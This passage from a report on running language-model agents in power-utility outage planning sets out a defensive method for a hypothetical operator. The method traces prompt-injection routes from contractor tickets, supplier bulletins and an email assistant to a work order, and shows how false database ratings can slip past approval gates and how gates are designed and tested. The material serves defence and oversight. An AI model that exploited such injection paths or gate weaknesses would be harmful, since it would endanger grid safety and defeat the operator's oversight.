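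The best evidence for this position is the Greek benchmark, where such limits held with every model tested. Planning studies also let a utility learn how agents fail before it relies on them for anything urgent.

However, Picault and Goubet acknowledge that several problems must be solved before operational use. Agents have to recover from errors in long studies, and engineers must be able to trace every summary to the underlying data.

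This position and the agencies' advice both keep people in charge and restrict access. They differ mainly on whether a language model may work with sensitive grid data and whether its advice counts as low-risk when a person has to approve it.

### The case for adopting faster

Part of the case for adopting AI quickly is the workload that Picault and Goubet describe. Another part, raised in the trade magazine POWER, is the threat of AI-assisted attacks. The magazine reports on Project Glasswing, a coalition of 12 technology companies that Anthropic announced in April 2026 to find software flaws before attackers do. The coalition's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system widely used in firewalls.

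Utilities are badly placed to respond because their control software is often old and slow to patch. The security company Palo Alto Networks says the fastest AI-assisted attacks go from first access to data theft in 25 minutes. Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Amazon Web Services reports that AI cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes.

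A slow official process may not keep AI out of a utility, because engineers who have no approved assistant may start using several unapproved ones. CrowdStrike, a security company, found more than 1,800 AI applications across its customers' systems, many of which security teams had not approved.

These figures come from companies that sell security or cloud services. *POWER* uses them to argue for software inventories, unified monitoring and faster patching, and does not call for agents in control rooms. An AI tool can search firewall logs without access to outage schedules. The threat of attack is therefore a good reason to adopt defensive AI quickly, but not to connect agents to operational decisions, because each new connection may give attackers another way in.

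The workload argument applies more directly to control rooms and planning offices, but it still lacks a fair comparison of how much time agents save experts after accounting for the time spent checking and correcting the output.

### Whether approval and gates hold under pressure

Much of the dispute depends on how many errors the safeguards would stop in real work. Suppose agents produce N seriously wrong drafts a year, a gate stops a share g of them, and staff stop a share h of those that remain. The number that get through is

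$$N(1-g)(1-h)$$

If ten drafts a year are wrong, the gate stops 90% of them and staff catch 90% of the rest, one gets through every ten years. If staff under pressure catch only 30%, seven get through every ten years. If the gate also relies on the same false records as the agents and stops only 30%, about five get through every year. Supporters of supervised advisers and supporters of waiting could both accept this formula and disagree only about the values.

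How well a gate works depends on what it checks. Code can reliably enforce a list of approved tools or an approval step, but the tests by Rafy and Xia showed that gates predicting physical effects are only as accurate as their data.

There is much less evidence on h. The experiment with doctors did not involve control-room staff, and the Greek and nuclear tests used a program in place of a human approver. A utility could measure h by having its staff review drafts with planted errors on a training simulator, first on a quiet day and then during a simulated storm.

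The test would also need a group working without agents, because engineers make mistakes too and may miss problems when overloaded. If the group with agents let fewer errors through than the group without them, even during the storm, delaying adoption would carry a safety risk. If it caught a much smaller share of errors during the storm, the utility would have good reason to keep agents out of urgent decisions, even if they worked well for planned maintenance.

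## What an operator should analyse: a worked method

Before testing how many wrong drafts its staff catch, an operator should find out which errors could reach staff and by what route. The eight steps below do this for the maintenance-outage example. The operator and its figures, such as its 20 outage requests a week, are hypothetical.

### Steps 1 and 2: list the parts and check the drawing

The operator begins by listing every agent, tool, store, credential and supplier, with a named person responsible for each.

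| Kind | Entries in the outage example |
|---|---|
| Agents | P, D, G, C and R |
| Tools | Ticket search, bulletin search, database queries, simulator, work-order drafting |
| Stores | Network database M, case file S, ticket archive |
| Credentials | One login per agent, all from the company's identity service |
| Suppliers | One model supplier, one cloud provider, the simulator's maker, the manufacturers that publish bulletins |

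This list goes out of date whenever someone starts another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents that are running. Reid and colleagues add that each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, because two copies of G may be working on different requests.

In step 2, the operator draws an arrow for every permission to read, write or call something, then compares the drawing with the logs of its networks, databases and file servers. The agents' own logs are not enough because, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors. Approval screens can also be incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues describe some that show each agent's tools separately, so nobody sees the whole sequence when a task crosses several agents.

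Suppose the file server's log shows six accounts writing to S, but the drawing has only five. The sixth belongs to an assistant that a maintenance planner uses to sort her email. It saves notes in the same folder, which unintentionally connects it to all five agents.

### Steps 3 and 4: mark the outside sources and trace where they lead

Step 3 is to mark every source that an outsider can write to. Contractors write the tickets, and suppliers write the bulletins. Anyone who knows the planner's email address can send text to the email assistant. The simulator's maker wrote the tool description that G reads, but the operator can remove this source by having its engineers review a stored copy and giving G that copy instead.

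No outsider can write to M directly, but an engineer may copy a line rating into it from a manufacturer's data sheet. The operator should therefore mark M as an indirect route for false facts.

Step 4 is to trace paths from these sources to every write tool and every piece of advice that staff act on. In the example, both lead to R's draft work order. Tickets and bulletins can each reach it by the eight paths from D to R counted earlier. The email assistant adds five more, because R can read its notes in S directly or receive their content from P, which may have read the notes itself or received the content from D, G or C. The total is 2 × 8 + 5 = 21 paths.

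Numbers need a separate trace. A rating passes from M to G, then to P and R, and C's check starts from M too.

### Attack graphs and STPA

Security analysts often record this kind of tracing in an attack graph. Each node is something the attacker has achieved, such as "D repeats the false claim", and each arrow points to a further step this makes possible. A node may require all the steps leading to it or only one of them. For example, to get a generator requirement left out of a work order, an attacker needs both D to repeat a false claim and the approver to miss the omission. The claim can reach R by any one of the eight paths.

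The graph also shows the smallest set of links the operator must guard to cover every path. Everything R reads from other agents comes from P or S, so two links need guarding. A gate between P and R would achieve little while S was open, because a false claim could still reach R through S. If R can no longer read S, every path must use the link from P to R, and one gate can cover them all.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that the operator wants to avoid, whether or not there is an attacker. It has four stages:

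1. Name the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could happen.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, because many risks in agentic systems arise from interactions between parts rather than from a flaw in any one part. Their guidance gives no test results comparing STPA with other methods on such systems, so the recommendation rests on this reasoning.

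In the outage example, the loss is a power cut in a town, and the hazard is a line carrying more power than it safely can. As before, the outage would put 120 megawatts on a neighbouring line whose true limit is 100, but here a local generator can supply 30, which would reduce the flow to 90. The relevant control actions are approving the outage and running the generator. An analyst can use STPA's questions to find an unsafe version of each.

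*The approver authorises the outage without requiring the generator, although the neighbouring line cannot carry 120 megawatts.* The false rating of 125 in M could cause this, because nothing in R's draft would contradict it.

*The generator stops before the line under maintenance is back in service.* The draft might schedule the generator from 08:00 to 16:00 to match the planned work. If the crew finishes at 18:00 and nobody tells the power station, the neighbouring line is overloaded for two hours.

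An attack graph would probably miss the second case, because it involves no attacker or false data and every agent did what its task required. The operator can prevent it by stating in the work order that the generator must run until the control room confirms that the line is back in service.

| | Attack graph | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What an attacker can reach | A loss the operator wants to avoid |
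| Best at finding | Every route to a target, and where to block them | Missing feedback, bad timing, and harm from parts that work as designed |
| Main weakness | Leaves out accidents | Does not rank dangers by probability, and depends on the analysts' knowledge |
| Main result in the example | Close S, then put a gate between P and R | Tie the generator's running time to the line's return |

An operator would benefit from using both methods. The attack graph helps it decide which connections to change, and STPA helps it decide what a safe work order must contain.

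### Step 5: find what the parts share

| Shared dependency | Who relies on it | What could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Network database M | G and C | The study and its check accept the same wrong rating |
| One supplier's model | All five agents | G and C misread the same table |
| Identity service | All five agents and the staff | Nobody can log in, or an intruder can pose as any agent |
| Cloud provider | All five agents and S | All the advice stops at once |

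M is the most serious weakness, so the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a temperature sensor on the neighbouring line.

A line's heating grows roughly with the square of the current. If the voltage is steady and the weather matches the conditions assumed for the rating, then

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta T_{\max}} \approx \left(\frac{P}{P_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where ΔT is how much warmer the line is than the air, P is the power it carries, and the subscript "max" marks the permitted limits. On an ordinary day the line carries 60 megawatts. With a true limit of 100, its temperature rise should be 36% of the permitted rise. With a limit of 125, it should be only 23%. If the line may get 50 degrees Celsius warmer than the air, the expected rises are 18 and 11.5 degrees. Engineers would need readings from many days to correct for sun and wind, but they could find the false rating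 before anyone took a line out of service.

Xia's experiments on a simulated distribution grid suggest that whether a measurement counts as independent evidence depends on the threat. A second reading from the solar installations was useless under attack, but nearly as informative as a customer meter when only the grid records were wrong. The operator should therefore note which errors each source could reveal. For example, a sensor whose line number comes from M might not reveal a labelling error in M.

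The gate's choice of what to measure must also be protected from false data. Xia's gate approved 15% of unsafe requests when it chose meters by estimated voltage, which the attacker could falsify, but about 3% when it chose them by the predicted change in voltage. In the outage example, M's false rating makes the neighbouring line look less heavily loaded than it is. The gate should therefore choose which lines to measure by how much power the outage would add to them, not by how close they are to their limits according to M.

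Independent checks also reject some safe requests, mostly in close cases. Xia's meter check wrongly rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the voltage limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Xia suggests reserving such checks for requests with a small predicted margin. For line ratings, this would save effort but could miss false ratings, because the margin is calculated from M. A false rating of 200 would make the outage look so safe that nobody would check it, so the operator should also check every line periodically.

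### Step 6: estimate spread, detection and consequence

Few utilities will have good data for these estimates, so the operator should write down ranges. A false note in S has four readers besides D. If each accepts it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, R = mq gives an average of 0.4 to 3.6 misled readers. If D could send its note only to P, the range would be 0.1 to 0.9.

| Error | Spread | Time to detection | Physical consequence |
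|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket wrongly says that no generator is needed | 0.4 to 3.6 other agents | Minutes if a check catches it, otherwise until the line overloads | One line 20 megawatts over its limit |
| M lists a limit of 125 instead of 100 | Every study that depends on the line | 1 to 52 weeks | The same overload, possibly on several occasions |

If the overloaded line trips, the town loses 120 megawatts. An interruption of one to six hours would leave 120 to 720 megawatt-hours undelivered. The failure could also spread to other lines, and an engineer has to simulate that to estimate its effects.

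For a wrong record, the expected number of bad answers before someone finds the error is

$$N = \lambda T f$$

where λ is the number of requests per week, T the number of weeks until detection, and f the share of requests that the error would turn from unsafe to apparently safe. With 20 requests a week, 1 to 52 weeks, and a share between 0.1% and 1%, N is between 0.02 and about 10.

This range is too wide to support a decision. The uncertainty about T widens it by a factor of 52 and the uncertainty about f by a factor of 10, so the operator should first find out how quickly it discovers wrong records, for example by looking up how long past errors in M lasted. If a weekly comparison with the sensors reliably found the error, N would be at most 0.2.

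### Step 7: cut, narrow or gate

Some agents may be unnecessary. Reid and colleagues advise against using an autonomous agent for a task that a fixed sequence of steps can do. If P sends R a completed form, a template could turn the form into a work order without using a language model, which could follow a planted instruction. The operator in the example keeps R because staff like the explanations it writes, and changes the connections instead.

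| Connection | Decision | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant writes to S | Cut | The planner has to copy useful notes by hand |
| D reads and writes S | Cut | G and C see background from tickets only if P passes it on |
| R reads and writes S | Cut | R's drafts have less detail about the site |
| D reports to P | Narrow to a form that gives the source of each entry | Unusual information may not fit the form |
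| P reports to R | Narrow to a form and add a gate | Some good orders wait for a person |
| G and C read M | Keep, but compare ratings with the sensors | The cost of the sensors, and some false alarms |

P, G and C can still use S for their working notes, but the eight paths from D to R fall to one, D → P → R. The email assistant's five paths disappear, and the total for all outside sources falls from 21 to 2, one for tickets and one for bulletins.

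The gate is between P and R. It reads the simulator's own record and allows the order only if the study is complete, covers the right line and requires no condition that is missing from the form. This stops a ticket from removing the generator requirement. The gate can't catch the false rating of 125, so M remains a common weakness that only the independent measurement addresses.

The operator can recover some of the lost usefulness by showing the approver the original ticket beside R's draft. A remark about a flooded access road then reaches a person without passing through any agent. Copying notes by hand might take three minutes per request, or an hour a week. Removing 19 of the 21 paths justifies that extra work. If the change added an hour to *every* request, it would probably cancel the time saved by the agents, and the operator should consider a simpler system.

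### Step 8: inject faults, then switch the agents off

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system by introducing faults where its parts meet. The tests should begin in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and become more realistic as the operator gains confidence in the controls. In the outage example, the operator would use copies of M and S.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
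|---|---|
| A ticket wrongly says that no generator is needed | The gate stops the order because the simulator's record requires one |
| The copy of M lists 125 instead of 100 | The comparison with the sensor flags the line |
| The simulator stops after 60 of 185 contingencies | The gate stops the order because the study is incomplete |
| C does not answer | The gate stops the order because the check is missing |
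| Two runs of the same study disagree | The system refers the request to an engineer |

Each fault needs many trials, because a language model may respond differently to the same input. An operator would need about 300 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% fail, according to the formula used for the Greek assistant's tests. Here too, the claim would cover only faults like those in the test.

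The operator should also switch the agents off for a day and have staff handle requests using only the simulator and database. This shows whether staff can manage without the agents and how much time the agents save. Reid and colleagues also suggest permanently reserving some decisions for people, to maintain their skills. If staff handled one request in ten by hand, they would practise on two a week, and the operator could keep comparing their work with the agents'.

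### Tracing a failure across the logs

Suppose a work order omits the generator despite all these precautions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused such an error, so it recommends a unified log of all exchanges between agents. In the outage example, every entry should include the request number, the time from a synchronised clock, and the version of the model or tool. Investigators could then put together a record like this:

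| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Ticket system | The contractor writes that no generator is needed |
| 09:05 | D | Reports the claim to P, with the ticket as its source |
| 09:20 | Simulator | Completes the study, which requires the generator |
| 09:22 | P | Fills in "no generator" and gives the simulation as its source |
| 09:23 | Gate | Accepts the form after reading the source P gave |

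With only the first two entries, investigators might have blamed the contractor. The full record shows that P gave a false source and that the gate relied on it instead of reading the simulator's record. The gate's fault is more important to fix, because the gate is meant to catch P's mistakes.

Better logs can't always identify a culprit because, as Reid and colleagues point out, harm sometimes results from several reasonable actions, with no decisive mistake. The separately approved outages that together take out both parallel lines are an example. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to particular roles beforehand, so the operator could make one person responsible for the combined outage schedule.

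For investigations, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA that looks for causes in the whole system. Here, investigators would ask why the designers let the gate accept P's claim without checking it. Before an incident, the operator can test its logs by having reviewers use them to reconstruct completed requests, and measuring how long the reviewers take and how often they are right.

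### When a model or tool changes

A safeguard that works with one model may not work with the next, as with the safety adviser in the simulated nuclear plant. The operator should therefore keep every model and tool on a fixed version, test each update before accepting it, and keep the old version in case the update has to be reversed.

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of a model | 5 and 8 |
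| New tool, or a new description of an existing one | 1 to 4, 7 and 8 |
| New outside source, such as suppliers' emails | 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Move of M to a new database | 2, 5 and 8 |

It helps to change one thing at a time. If the operator updates the model and the simulator together and errors double, it won't know which update was responsible without testing all four combinations of old and new versions.

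US government laboratories are building environments for this kind of test. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a test environment for language models and agents in power systems and OT. Users can vary the instructions, tools or surroundings and measure the effect of each change. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. An operator could test agent D this way by adding conflicting bulletins until its summaries become unreliable.

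Stormbreaker builds on an earlier environment called Mjölnir. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, Mjölnir estimates how likely a model is to behave unsafely, reveal sensitive data or perform worse when something fails. Utilities could use it to compare models, but they would still have to test the connections between their own agents.

STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems, according to ExecutiveGov) may eventually help with the estimates in step 6. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes plans to connect AI to emulated energy systems, simulate attacks, and use statistics to measure the effects and their uncertainty. Sandia's August 2026 announcement includes no results. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has a full-scale power grid on which researchers can test AI-enhanced control systems.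 A test there would provide better evidence about physical effects than an emulation, but would not show how a utility's own staff respond to advice.

### Where the operator's own reach ends

All eight steps assume that the operator can inspect and change what it finds. Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers, and whether the operator can do this depends on the system's tier.

| Tier | In the outage example | What the operator can do alone | What depends on others |
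|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The operator governs all five agents | Carry out all eight steps | Suppliers must give notice of changes |
| Federated: several organisations follow agreed rules | A contractor's agent files tickets and receives work orders | Restrict its own agents and check what arrives | Shared definitions, joint tests and incident reports |
| Open: no common authority | D deals with unknown agents on the internet | Treat every message as potentially hostile, or refuse contact | Public standards for identity and conduct |

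An operator can leave the first tier without noticing. If a contractor starts using an agent to write its tickets, the system includes an agent that the operator does not govern, even though the operator's drawing has not changed. The contract should therefore require contractors to disclose such agents. Renting a language model from a supplier does not by itself change the tier, because the operator still governs the agent that uses it.

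D could also move the operator into the open tier by following a link in a bulletin to an outside service. Reid and colleagues recommend allowing agents to connect only to approved services and having them read links from other parties as text without following them. The operator can enforce this rule on its own.

Other problems need an agreement between organisations, because even a structured form can fail if they use a word differently. For instance, the operator's agent might write "out of service" to mean that the breakers are open, while the contractor's agent interprets it to mean that the line is earthed and safe to touch. Both agents would accept the form, and a worker who touched the line could die. Shared rules have to define such terms, and the crew should still test the line on site before touching it.

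Logs also stop at the boundary between organisations. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign its own part of a shared record, although a signature would not show that the record is true. They also recommend joint tests, since the operator can't inspect the contractor's agent. Without an agreement to test jointly, the operator can build a stand-in for that agent, but the test is then only as reliable as the operator's guesses about how the real agent behaves.

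Some risks affect a whole region. Reid and colleagues describe grid-management agents from different organisations that each use a reasonable share of a transmission line's capacity but together exceed the line's limit. No single utility can prevent this by restricting its own agents. The body that coordinates the grid would have to set and enforce quotas.

### Questions that should stop a deployment

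The operator should set any numerical limits before it sees the test results. If any answer falls in the right-hand column, the operator should stop the deployment until it has fixed the cause.

| Question | Answer that should stop the deployment |
|---|---|
| Do the logs show connections that are missing from the drawing? | Yes, and nobody can explain or close them |
| Can outside text reach a write tool or a work order without passing a gate? | Yes |
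| Does the check on a dangerous action use evidence that the agents did not use? | No |
| How long would a wrong record last before someone noticed? | Nobody can give a range |
| How many planted errors do staff catch on a busy day? | Fewer than the limit set in advance, or nobody has tested it |
| Can staff do the work safely with the agents switched off? | No |
| Can an investigator trace a work order to its sources and to a responsible person? | No |
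| Can a supplier change a model or tool before the operator has tested the new version? | Yes |
| Do the agents do better than the present method or a single agent, after counting the time spent on checks? | No, or nobody has compared them |
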